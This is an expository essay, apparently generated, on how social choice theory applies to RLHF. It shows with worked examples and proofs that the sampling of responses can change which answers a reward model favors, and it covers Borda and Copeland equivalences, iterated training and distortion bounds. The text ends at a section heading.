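# Fixed candidate lists in voting and open-ended outputs in AI training

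## Where the options come from in an election and in AI training

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one collective decision. Its textbook model assumes that the list of candidates is complete before anybody votes, which suits an election for mayor. Developers of language models use a broadly similar procedure. People compare texts that a model has written, and the developers adjust the model toward the kind of text that people prefer. A growing number of researchers study this procedure with the tools of voting theory. Of the theory's assumptions, the fixed list of candidates fits this procedure worst. A language model can produce any text, so nobody can list the options beforehand, and the few texts that people compare usually come from the model being trained.

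### The model of an election

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes an election as two finite sets, the voters and the candidates. Theorists also call the candidates alternatives, a word that also covers policies, statements and pieces of text. Each voter submits a ballot, usually a ranking of all the alternatives from best to worst, and the ballots together form the profile. A voting rule is a function that takes any possible profile and returns a group decision, which can be a winner, several tied winners, or a ranking. The alternatives that voters judge form the menu, which in the textbook model includes every alternative that exists.

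*Voting Rules* (Singh, 2026), the notes of a Harvard lecture by the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia, gives a small example in which three voters rank four alternatives.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | a | b |
| | b | b | c |
| | c | c | d |
| Worst | d | d | a |

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. In the example, a is the Condorcet winner because voters 1 and 2 rank it first. In the Borda count, with m alternatives on the menu, each voter gives m − 1 points to their favourite, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last. Here b wins with 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 points, ahead of a with 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, c with 4 and d with 1. Both ideas go back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument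 over which of them was right is still open.

Each Borda point is one pairwise win. A voter who ranks b second out of four prefers b to two rivals and so gives it two points. The chance that one of the three voters, chosen at random, prefers b to a randomly chosen rival is 7/9, and the same chance for a is 6/9. Work on AI training mostly uses this form, in which an alternative's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to one drawn at random from the menu. The score therefore depends on who the rivals are. If c and d are removed from the example, a wins the Borda count by two points to one, although no voter has changed how they rank a and b.

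### Who writes the ballot paper

Somebody has to supply the menu. In elections for public office, parties and nomination rules do it, and voting theorists take over once nominations have closed. In a referendum the menu can be as short as two lines. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use the British referendum of 2016 as their example: voters could keep the status quo or make a clean break with the European Union. The ballot offered no intermediate arrangement, so nobody could choose one, though some such compromise might have had far more support than either answer. (That is a conjecture, naturally, since nobody put the compromises to a vote.)

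Participatory budgeting gives residents more options. They decide together how to spend part of a public budget, choosing among all the bundles of proposed projects that the budget can cover. Twenty proposals make about a million bundles, though some may cost too much. But as Fish and colleagues point out, every bundle consists of projects that somebody proposed earlier, so residents cannot choose a playground that nobody proposed.

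On Polis, an online platform for public consultation, participants write the options themselves. They post short statements about an issue and vote on one another's statements, so the list of options grows during the voting. Collaborative drafting works in much the same way. *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing (Full Version)* (2025) models it with an infinite set of possible paragraphs for, say, a group's mission statement, but notes that in practice the set contains only the finite number of paragraphs people have proposed. In the model, new paragraphs and preferences about old ones arrive in a single stream.

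Real lists of options are thus much less fixed than the theory assumes. Every theorem still applies once the proposals are in and are treated as the set of alternatives, but the theorems don't cover whether those alternatives were any good. The complaint about the referendum concerned its options, and a better voting rule could not have answered it, since a rule can do little with two options except count the majority. In civic life, people usually leave the quality of the options to politics.

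### From a prompt to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to train a language model on people's comparisons of its outputs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to continuing and summarizing text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Both papers set out the procedure in full, and current surveys still describe the same stages.

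The starting point is a model that already writes fluent text and has usually been trained further on answers that people wrote. Mathematically, the model is a policy π that assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y for each prompt x.

OpenAI took most of the prompts from customers who were trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT, and asked its labelers to write others. A prompt sets the question, so in voting terms each prompt is a separate election.

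For each prompt, the developers then have the model generate several responses, four in the work of Ziegler and colleagues and between four and nine for InstructGPT. These responses are the first set of alternatives in the process, and they are the menu in the strict sense. The language model is the generator, and the probabilities with which it produces each response are the sampling distribution D. Engineering choices shape D. For instance, Ziegler and colleagues lowered the "temperature", a setting that concentrates sampling on likelier text, because this gave better samples. It also made unusual responses less likely to reach a labeler.

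A person then compares the responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, and collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. This would be an unusual election, because often only one person votes on a given set of responses. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5 percent of their queries to five labelers each, to measure agreement.

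From the comparisons the developers fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives any prompt and response a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y to y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

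Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means that people prefer y about 73 percent of the time, and a lead of two points about 88 percent. Training searches for the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimizing

$$-\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where y⁺ is the response that the person preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected. (For choices of the best out of four, Ziegler and colleagues used a four-way version of the same formula.) A much larger set of alternatives enters at this stage. The data concern sampled responses, but the fitted function has a value for every string that could follow the prompt, which is to say for the whole universe of alternatives. The scores also bear a close relation to the Borda count.

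Last comes the optimization of the policy. The developers change π so that its responses earn high scores, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the policy they started with, π_ref:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. Ziegler and colleagues say the penalty preserves some variety in the output and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is trustworthy. They also used it to keep the text coherent in their style tasks, where the labelers had judged only style.

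If the optimization could reach its ideal endpoint, the result would have a simple form, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, also derive (they write 1/β for the weight of the penalty):

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The final policy again covers the whole universe of responses, but each response's probability starts from the one the old policy gave it. A response that the old policy could never produce stays at zero, however much people would have liked it. Language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so in practice responses are usually very unlikely rather than excluded. The exponential also magnifies small differences in reward. With β = 0.1, a half-point lead multiplies the odds of one response over another by e⁵, or about 148.

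The developers can then repeat the process. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons of outputs from the current best policy, fitting a new reward model and training a new policy. In the second round, the options come from the policy trained in the first.

### Four differences that are easy to run together

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, set the two procedures side by side. Their comparison comes to this:

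| | Social choice | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Fixed and finite, such as the candidates in an election | A structured but infinite space, from which evaluators see only samples |
| Input | A fixed set of voters, often with a full ranking from each | Evaluators who may not represent the population, each comparing a few alternatives |
| Goal | One winner, or the top few | A function that scores any alternative, even one that nobody has seen |
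| Evaluation | Axioms, or the worst-case loss of utility (distortion) | Accuracy of the reward model, or quality of the policy, over all prompts and responses |

Dai and Fleisig define an alternative as a prompt together with its response, because the goal in the right-hand column requires a single function to score all such pairs. They then rewrite several axioms of voting theory to fit this definition. Their contrast between "fixed and finite" and "infinite" combines four features that can occur separately and call for separate remedies: the universe of alternatives is very large, it is not listed, people judge only a small part of it, and the system in training generates the options that people see.

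Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a response of 200 tokens is a paragraph or two. With the vocabulary rounded to 50,000, there are 50,000²⁰⁰ possible responses of that length, or about 10⁹⁴⁰. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁸⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁴⁰ would remain, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

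But a very large set of alternatives is not new in itself. Economists have long described consumers who choose among infinitely many bundles of goods. A town that votes on a tax rate between 0 and 10 percent also has infinitely many alternatives. If every voter has an ideal rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it, each voter's preference over all the rates can be described by that one number, and the median of the voters' ideal rates is a Condorcet winner. Dai and Fleisig mention the literature on metric preferences, which places alternatives in a geometric space and uses distance to determine what voters prefer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a finite example in which a group must accept or reject each of n propositions. There are 2ⁿ possible outcomes, but the set is still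 easy to comprehend.

For both the tax rate and the propositions, anybody can describe the whole set of options in advance and say where a given option lies in it. Nobody can do this for all the statements one might make about abortion. In Fish and colleagues' model, the algorithm receives the list of participants and the number of statements to choose, but neither the universe of statements nor anyone's preferences over it. It can only query a generator for a new statement or query how much a given person would agree with a given statement. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) also gives the algorithm only query access, in this case to an unknown distribution over infinitely many alternatives. Even a small set of options can lack a list. For example, a committee that asks the room for suggestions about where to hold its next meeting may have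 a dozen workable venues and no list of them.

Human judgments are also scarce in AI training. The 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model, at nine responses each, could have produced at most about 300,000 responses to judge. Dai and Fleisig add that each evaluator sees few of the alternatives, and few evaluators see any given alternative. Halpern and colleagues identify three ways a reward model has to extrapolate: from the responses people judged to other responses, from the prompts in the data to other prompts, and from the hired annotators to the population at large. Voting theorists know a milder form of the problem from Polis, where busy consultations gather more statements than anyone will read and most of the possible votes are missing. There, the organizers have a complete list of the statements and could eventually collect the missing votes, whereas people could never judge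 every possible 200-token response.

None of these three features depends on where the options come from. In RLHF, the policy being trained generates the options, and it continues to do so as training changes it. The closest political equivalent would be an election in which the winner of each round drafted the ballot for the next.

Ziegler and colleagues tested how much this matters. In their offline runs, people compared only samples from the original model. In the online runs, the researchers kept sampling from the policy as it changed and retrained the reward model 19 times. Labelers preferred the online version 71 percent of the time for summaries of Reddit posts, but the two versions came out about even on the simpler style tasks. Comparisons of the original model's samples can therefore be enough, but they were not for summarization, the harder task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with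 Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) presents a later remedy. Because outputs drift away from the comparison data during training (they tend to get longer, for example), its method retrains the reward model on the new policy's own samples. This corrects the scores, but the policy still determines which outputs are available to compare. If it seldom produces a certain kind of answer, that kind will seldom be compared, whatever people might think of it, and hiring more labelers will not change that.

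Responses sampled from one source also tend to resemble each other, which makes them hard to rank. When Ziegler and colleagues judged sets of four samples, any two of the researchers chose the same best sample only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Their agreement with the hired labelers was lower, at 38 percent for the sentiment task and 46 percent for the Reddit summaries.

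### The case for using voting theory anyway

Those figures also bear on whether voting theory applies to RLHF at all. On the usual statistical reading, annotators are interchangeable observers of one underlying quality, and their disagreements are errors that average out. Some disagreements plainly are such errors, since the colleagues who agreed 60 percent of the time shared an understanding of the task and were trying to be consistent. On the statistical reading, the remaining problem is generalization to new outputs, which RLHF research has studied almost exclusively, according to Dai and Fleisig.

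The reading fails where people want different things, as they do about abortion policy. Fitting a single score to their choices then settles a conflict among them, whether or not anyone intended it to. The comparisons may not reveal whether such a conflict exists. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per annotator, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one that is evenly and bitterly divided. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had captured the preferences of a specific group, which consisted mostly of their labelers and researchers.

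Conitzer and colleagues conclude that social choice theory should guide how developers handle conflicting human judgments. They expect a principled method to be fairer, to give more accurate answers on questions of fact because a diverse group overlooks less, and to win broader acceptance. They give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives in which the same ballots produce a different ranking under each of three voting methods. The Borda count ranks the alternatives C, B, A; instant runoff, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round, gives A, B, C; and ranked pairs gives B, C, A. Developers who fit a reward model to conflicting judgments have also chosen a way to combine them, and it is better to make that choice knowingly. The argument applies whenever people disagree and a procedure turns their disagreement into one result, even if there is no fixed list of candidates.

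Conitzer and colleagues recognize that the alternatives are hard to define. They consider the possible settings of a network's parameters (impractical, because nobody could form a preference about them), a handful of responses sampled for a prompt, all possible responses, and probability distributions over responses. Distributions would suit controversial questions, where giving everyone the same answer may be unfair. Their concrete proposals mostly use the sampled responses. In one, a jury ranks the sampled responses to a prompt, and a voting rule combines the rankings before anyone trains a reward model. In another, the deployed system generates many candidate responses to a user's prompt, predicts how a representative set of evaluators would rate each, and returns the winner of the simulated vote. In both, a model or some other author produces the options before the voting rule is applied.

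## How the sampled responses shape what the model learns

Conitzer and colleagues propose juries and simulated votes that would deliberately put a voting rule into AI training. Ordinary RLHF already applies a voting rule, although its developers designed it as a statistical fit. When people disagree, a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to their choices ranks the responses by Borda score. This score compares each response with the others the generator produced, weighted by how often it produced them. Changing the sampling can therefore reverse the order of two responses even if nobody's preferences change.

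### Why the reward follows the Borda score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied this result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assuming that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared. Halpern and colleagues give a version in which both responses in a pair are drawn independently from any sampling distribution D.

Fix a prompt, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share of the population that prefers response y to response z, counted as ½ when y and z are the same. The Borda score of y against D is

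$$B(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z).$$

With unlimited comparisons, the loss that training minimizes becomes

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y}\sum_{z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

The theorem is that if r is a finite minimizer of this loss, then for any two responses that D can produce, the one with the higher Borda score has the higher reward.

To prove it, change r(y) slightly and hold every other reward fixed. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and P(z ≻ y) = 1 − P(y ≻ z), so the terms that involve y combine into

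$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\sum_z D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big].$$

At the minimum this derivative is zero. Since D(y) is positive, the sum must be zero, which means that

$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = B(y).$$

The left side is the average win rate that the reward model predicts for y against a random sample, and the right side is the true average win rate. Define f(t) = Σ D(z) σ(t − r(z)). This function is the same for every response, and it increases with t because each of its terms does. Since the Borda score B(y) equals f(r(y)), ranking responses by Borda score gives the same order as ranking them by reward.

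Halpern and colleagues trace the identity in the last formula to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

The theorem relies on two large idealizations. First, it assumes that the preferences are known for every pair of responses that D can produce, whereas for InstructGPT one person typically ranked at most nine responses. Second, it assumes that training can adjust each response's reward without changing any other. A real reward model is a neural network whose scores all depend on shared parameters, so it can order responses wrongly even when every annotator agrees. The theorem also has a smaller technical condition, that a finite minimizer exists. If one response wins every comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores.

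They also apply the result beyond disagreement between people, to any "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. One of their examples is a set of comparisons published by Anthropic, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Another is a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants, most of whose users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. RLHF then teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for the majority but greatly harms poorer students. In both cases, RLHF resolves the conflict by Borda count.

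Of two responses, the one with the higher Borda score has its probability grow by the larger factor at the ideal endpoint of training. It may still be the less probable of the two, because the reference policy may have given the other a much higher probability to begin with.

### One population, two orders

Suppose 60 percent of people rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them b, c, a. Each entry in this table is the share of people who prefer the row's response to the column's.

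| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| c | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the generator produces all three equally often, each Borda score is the average of a row. Response a scores 1.7/3 = 0.567 and b scores 1.9/3 = 0.633, so b leads. Now suppose that D is 0.45 for a, 0.45 for b and 0.10 for c. The scores become

$$B(a) = 0.45(0.5) + 0.45(0.6) + 0.10(0.6) = 0.555,$$
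$$B(b) = 0.45(0.4) + 0.45(0.5) + 0.10(1) = 0.505,$$

and a leads. Nobody has changed their mind about anything.

To find the point where the order changes, write q for c's share of the samples and subtract one score from the other. Against a or b, a does 0.1 better than b. Against c it does 0.4 worse. Hence

$$B(a) - B(b) = 0.1(1-q) - 0.4q = 0.1 - 0.5q,$$

which is positive exactly when q is below 0.2. How a and b divide the remaining samples makes no difference. If the larger group is a share p of the population instead of 60 percent, the same subtraction gives a threshold of 2p − 1. A majority of 51 percent would keep a ahead only if c made up less than 2 percent of the samples.

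There is something to be said for each of these winners. Response a is the Condorcet winner. Response b is the compromise, which everyone ranks first or second. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count tends to favor broadly acceptable responses over ones with narrower but stronger support, and its critics complain that this rewards blandness. In the example, though, the compromise wins only if c comes up often enough, since b owes its whole lead to beating c unanimously. With c gone, the Borda count is a plain majority vote between a and b. The generator has in effect chosen between two ideas of what a good collective decision is, and a developer who looked only at the fitted rewards would not know it. (Voting theorists usually discuss this kind of dependence on a third option under the heading of independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that people state in more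 than one way.)

The fitted rewards also obscure the problem by misstating how people compare a and b. With equal sampling and c's reward set at 0, the best-fit rewards are about 1.24 for a and 1.55 for b. These imply that 42 percent of people prefer a to b, when 60 percent do. No single set of rewards can reproduce all three pairwise results, so the fit matches each response's average win rate but gets this pair wrong.

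Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators under such a rule can gain by misreporting. Here the 60 percent could claim to prefer c to b. Under equal sampling, b's score would then drop to 0.433 and a would win with its 0.567. If c were already rarely sampled, the 60 percent would have no reason to misreport.

How common such reversals are depends on the pattern of disagreement. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study the question for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a Bradley–Terry reward. Its ideal result has a convenient form:

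$$\pi^{*}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,B(y)/\beta}.$$

In IPO, the Borda score takes the place of the reward. Chen and colleagues prove that no sampling distribution fixed in advance makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every population that has one. For each such population, however, some distribution does, and it can be a natural one that samples better responses more often. They also construct populations whose majority preferences form a consistent ranking, but where IPO can put the best response in any position except last, depending on the sampling distribution.

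Chen and colleagues show that IPO keeps the right order under any sampling if preferences become stronger along the ranking. This means that the share preferring the first response to the third is at least as large as both the share preferring the first to the second and the share preferring the second to the third. Bradley–Terry preferences always have this property. The example lacks it because only 60 percent prefer a to c, while everyone prefers b to c. If annotators were noisy observers of one underlying quality, as the usual statistical reading assumes, the sampling could change how fast training learns the order but, with enough data, not the order itself.

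### When the trained model writes the next menu

In repeated training, the sampling distribution in the example changes without the developer resetting it. Suppose the first round samples a, b and c equally, the reference policy also produces them equally often, and the weight β of the penalty is 1. The first reward favors b, and the ideal policy for it produces b 51 percent of the time, a 38 percent and c 11 percent.

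If the developers sample from this policy and ask the same people again, c is below the 20 percent threshold. The second reward is about 1.70 for a, about 1.51 for b and again 0 for c. With the same reference policy as before, the second round ends with a at 50 percent, b at 41 and c at 9. In further rounds, c stays below 20 percent and a stays ahead. If the developers had stopped after one round, b would have been the most common answer, and with a smaller β it would have been almost the only one. The first round favored b because of comparisons with c, but it also made c rare, so that reason no longer applied in the second round.

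This illustration assumes three responses and unlimited data, and nobody has reported that exact sequence from a real training run. The sequence can arise only when new comparisons depend on the current policy, as they do in some methods but not others.

In the simplest pipeline, the responses a model writes during reinforcement learning don't change the human comparisons it learns from. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi et al., 2025) describes standard RLHF as learning from an offline dataset, whose pairs come from the model before reinforcement learning. The policy writes new responses during reinforcement learning, but the reward model scores them and no person compares them. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the recorded choices, also uses a fixed dataset in its original form. For these methods, D stays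 the same after the data is collected.

Other methods collect new comparisons of the model's responses as training proceeds. Ziegler and colleagues did this in their online runs, and Ouyang and colleagues did it between rounds of InstructGPT. Chen and colleagues list several methods from 2024 that collect new comparisons from the latest policy in each round, and they note reports that these do better than purely offline training. Some also replace the reference policy with a more recent one, an option that widely used open-source software now includes. In the example, this would delay the reversal by a round. After round two, b would still be the most common response, at 52 percent against 46, and a would overtake it in round three.

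A model can also act as the judge in the later rounds. *Spread Preference Annotation* (2024) samples two responses from the previous round's model and has the same model pick the winner, which is the response whose probability has grown more since the initial model. In the example, this judge would choose b over a in the second round because the first round promoted b, whereas people would have chosen a. New samples can correct the first round's order only if someone outside the loop judges them.

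Chen and colleagues analyze the loop over a long run and find that it can go wrong in two ways if the updates are large and most samples come from the current policy. The first occurs when majority preferences form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. When the policy mostly produces a, c has the best score because it beats a. Once c dominates the samples, b has the best score, and once b dominates, a does, so the policy can oscillate among the three forever.

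The other failure is collapse onto a few responses, which occurs when preferences are well ordered. Suppose people prefer one good response to another by 70 to 30, and both always beat a long tail of poor ones. The difference between the good responses' Borda scores is then 0.2 times their combined share of the samples. At a share of 10 percent, the difference is 0.02, which under IPO with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the more popular response over the other by 1.2. At 90 percent, the difference is 0.18, which multiplies those odds by 6. As training makes the poor responses rarer, the policy therefore also favors the more popular response more strongly, even though 30 percent of people prefer the other. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for a few strong responses and a weak tail, show similar behavior for DPO, and derive settings under which the loop stabilizes. Their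 experiments on real preference data agree with the theory.

### When the policy leaves the sampled range

The derivative in the proof has D(y), the probability that the generator produces response y, as a factor. If the generator never produces a response, the derivative is zero and the comparisons do not constrain that response's reward. If it rarely produces a response, the comparisons do constrain the reward, but there are very few of them. The next stage of training still raises the probability of whatever scores well, including responses that hardly anyone has compared. As a result, the score keeps rising while people's opinion of the outputs levels off or falls, which researchers call reward over-optimization.

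Errors in the reward do not by themselves make the outputs worse. Suppose true quality and the reward's error are independent and normally distributed across the reference policy's responses, with variances v and s². Reweighting the responses by e^{r/β} then raises average quality by v/β and average error by s²/β. The average reward rises by more than quality does, but quality still improves, and it improves more under stronger optimization (smaller β). For quality to decline, the errors have to get worse among the responses that optimization makes more likely.

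The sampled responses plausibly shape what the model learns. If the sampled answers run from 50 to 200 words and people mostly prefer the longer ones because they are more complete, a reward that rises steadily with length fits these comparisons well. But it also gives a rambling 600-word answer an excellent score, so training will push the policy toward such answers. The harm from relying on old samples depends heavily on the task, though. In the online runs of Ziegler and colleagues, fresh comparisons helped with summaries but hardly helped with style.

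In the three-response example, the reward has no estimation error. The first round used unlimited data and placed no constraints on the rewards, and its scores correctly summarize how a and b fare against the original samples. Those scores become a poor guide once c has almost disappeared, because the comparison that then matters is between a and b, which the fit got wrong. People have to compare the responses that the new policy produces, since better generalization would not fix this.

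For the same reason, Halpern and colleagues argue that a reward model should be judged by the policy it leads to. They also describe what the literature calls preference collapse, in which strong optimization can concentrate the output on a few responses even when many others have nearly as high a reward. A reward model can therefore do well on comparisons like those it was trained on and still produce a bad policy when optimized.

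### Taking the majority first

Developers can change the voting rule without changing the generator. If several people judge each pair of responses, developers can record only which response the majority preferred and fit the reward to those labels. Xiao and colleagues prove that, when every pair counts once, the resulting reward ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote, which is Copeland's rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems already reduce their labels to majorities.

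The proof of the Borda theorem carries over with each P(y ≻ z) rounded to 0 or 1. In the example, a beats two rivals, b beats one and c beats none, so the order is now a, b, c, however often c comes up. If pairs count in proportion to how often D produces them, a response's score is the share of samples it beats plus half its own share. For a this is D(b) + D(c) + D(a)/2, and for b it is D(c) + D(b)/2, so a is ahead under every D that gives all three some weight. The same calculation works whenever the majorities form a consistent ranking. It fails in a cycle because each response's score then depends on how common the response it beats is, so the sampling again determines the winner.

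The price is information. A majority of 51 percent and one of 99 percent leave the same label, and the 40 percent who dislike a most of all have no influence on the result. (When the majorities are perfectly consistent the best-fitting scores also grow without limit, so this version needs the penalty on large scores.)

Xiao and colleagues use the result to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though the Borda count violates several majority axioms. Developers rarely collect more than one judgment per pair. If exactly one person judges each pair, every recorded preference is already 0 or 1, so standard RLHF matches Copeland's rule and will find a Condorcet winner if the labels contain one.

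However, that winner is based on the recorded labels, and the population may have a different one. Suppose a different random person judges each of the three pairs in the example. Response a wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Response b wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4, because everyone prefers it to c. With the remaining probability of 0.24, the labels form a cycle. So a, the population's Condorcet winner, is less likely than b to win in the data. A network that pools such labels over many similar prompts would presumably fit their averages, which leads back toward the Borda score. Xiao and colleagues call the good behavior "largely incidental", a product of tight annotation budgets, and recommend taking majorities explicitly when there are several labels per pair.

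### How much welfare the sampling can cost

That sampling can reverse an order does not settle whether the reversal does much harm. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure harm as lost average utility. Each person in their model assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and compares responses by a Bradley–Terry rule of their own:

$$\Pr(\text{the person prefers } y \text{ to } z) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y)-u(z))\big).$$

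The number η sets how reliably choices follow utility. If a person picks their least favorite response over their favorite one time in a hundred, η is about 4.6. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose half of the possible utility, even with unlimited comparisons.

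| | Policy free to move anywhere | Policy must stay near the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about η/2 | at least about η/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about η/2 | about η/2 |
| RLHF | between about η and a multiple of η² | at least exponential in η; unbounded for some correlated pairs |

The first row comes from a population in which a small minority gives one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. Everyone else gives the special response 0 and the others a tiny utility, say 0.01. With η = 4.6, a minority of about 2.3 percent makes every comparison split 50–50 across the whole population. The special response has 2.3 times the average utility of any other, but no method can tell from the data which response it is. The exact bound is (η/2)(1 + e^{−η})/(1 − e^{−η}), which is also about 2.3 here.

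When there is no limit on how far the policy can move, RLHF selects the Borda winner. RLHF's distortion is then at most the square of that bound, about 5.5 at η = 4.6, for every sampling distribution D. So D can change which response wins, as it did with a and b, but the squared bound limits how bad the winner can be.

The limit disappears once the policy has to stay close to the reference policy, as it does in practice. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a construction that uses three responses. For example, let η = 5, and suppose 97 percent of people have utilities of 0.2 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c. The other 3 percent have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a and c. Overall, people prefer a to b 71 percent of the time. But if the generator produces c 150 times as often as either of the others, nearly all comparisons that involve a or b are against c. In those comparisons, b wins 3.6 percent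 of the time and a wins 3.2 percent, so the reward ranks b above a.

This would not matter if the policy could produce c, which most people like best. But suppose the reference policy splits its output almost evenly between a and b and almost never produces c. A policy that has to stay close to the reference is then limited to a and b. RLHF trains it to produce b, which has an average utility of 0.03, rather than a, which has 0.19. As η grows and the minority shrinks to match, the ratio of a's average utility to b's grows exponentially.

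The usual remedy for over-optimization, a penalty on distance from the reference policy π_ref, makes things worse here. It keeps a policy within the sampled range only if π_ref is similar to the distribution that produced the comparisons. The two are often similar in a first round of RLHF, because the reference policy writes the responses that people compare. Gölz and colleagues say they do not know how bad the distortion can be in that case, beyond the lower bound of about η. Their exponential result applies when the comparisons come from another source, such as a dataset of other models' outputs.

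All of this assumes that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from D. If some pairs appear more often than independent draws would produce, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded, whatever the value of η. Gölz and colleagues mention Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models. The site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, which is a sensible way to get precise estimates quickly but also affects what the ranking means when users want different things.

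Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) avoids the problem by not fitting a reward. It searches for a policy that at least ties with every other policy in the permitted neighborhood of the reference when compared across the whole population. In the construction above, it would compare a with b directly and choose a. In the 60–40 example, with no restriction on the policy, it chooses the Condorcet winner a under any D. Gölz and colleagues show that NLHF's distortion matches the best possible value, η/2, for every reference policy and every way of sampling pairs.

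Sampling still matters for NLHF because estimating the win rates requires enough comparisons. The guarantee includes an error term roughly proportional to 1/(D_min √n), where n is the number of people asked and D_min is the probability of the rarest response. If that response is ten times rarer, keeping the error term the same size requires a hundred times as many people. This is feasible for a handful of candidate responses. But over all the paragraphs that a language model might write, D_min is so small that the bound gives no useful guarantee.

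*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee from the whole population to many overlapping groups of users simultaneously. A system that knows something about its users can give different groups different answers, and the paper's method achieves the η/2 bound for every group specified in advance. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary NLHF.

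They also compare two ways of choosing which responses people see. The first draws pairs uniformly from the m candidates. The second takes one response from the current policy and draws the other uniformly from the remaining candidates. The number of comparisons their bound requires is proportional to m(m − 1)/2 for the first method and m − 1 for the second, or 45 against 9 for ten candidates. The second method concentrates on responses the policy is likely to give, but the uniform draw means they are still compared with responses it rarely gives. A response like c would keep appearing however rare training had made it. But drawing uniformly from the remaining candidates requires a list of them, and no such list exists for open-ended text. Developers can only sample more responses from a generator, and those samples follow the generator's own distribution.

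## What independence of irrelevant alternatives means when the options are generated

A third response's share of the samples can determine which of two others ranks higher. Voting theorists call this a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but they use that name for at least three conditions. Arrow's IIA concerns opinions of options not on offer, menu independence concerns which options are on offer, and Luce's condition concerns the probability of choosing each option. With generated text, a single training run can satisfy Arrow's and Luce's conditions while violating menu independence.

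### Three conditions with one name

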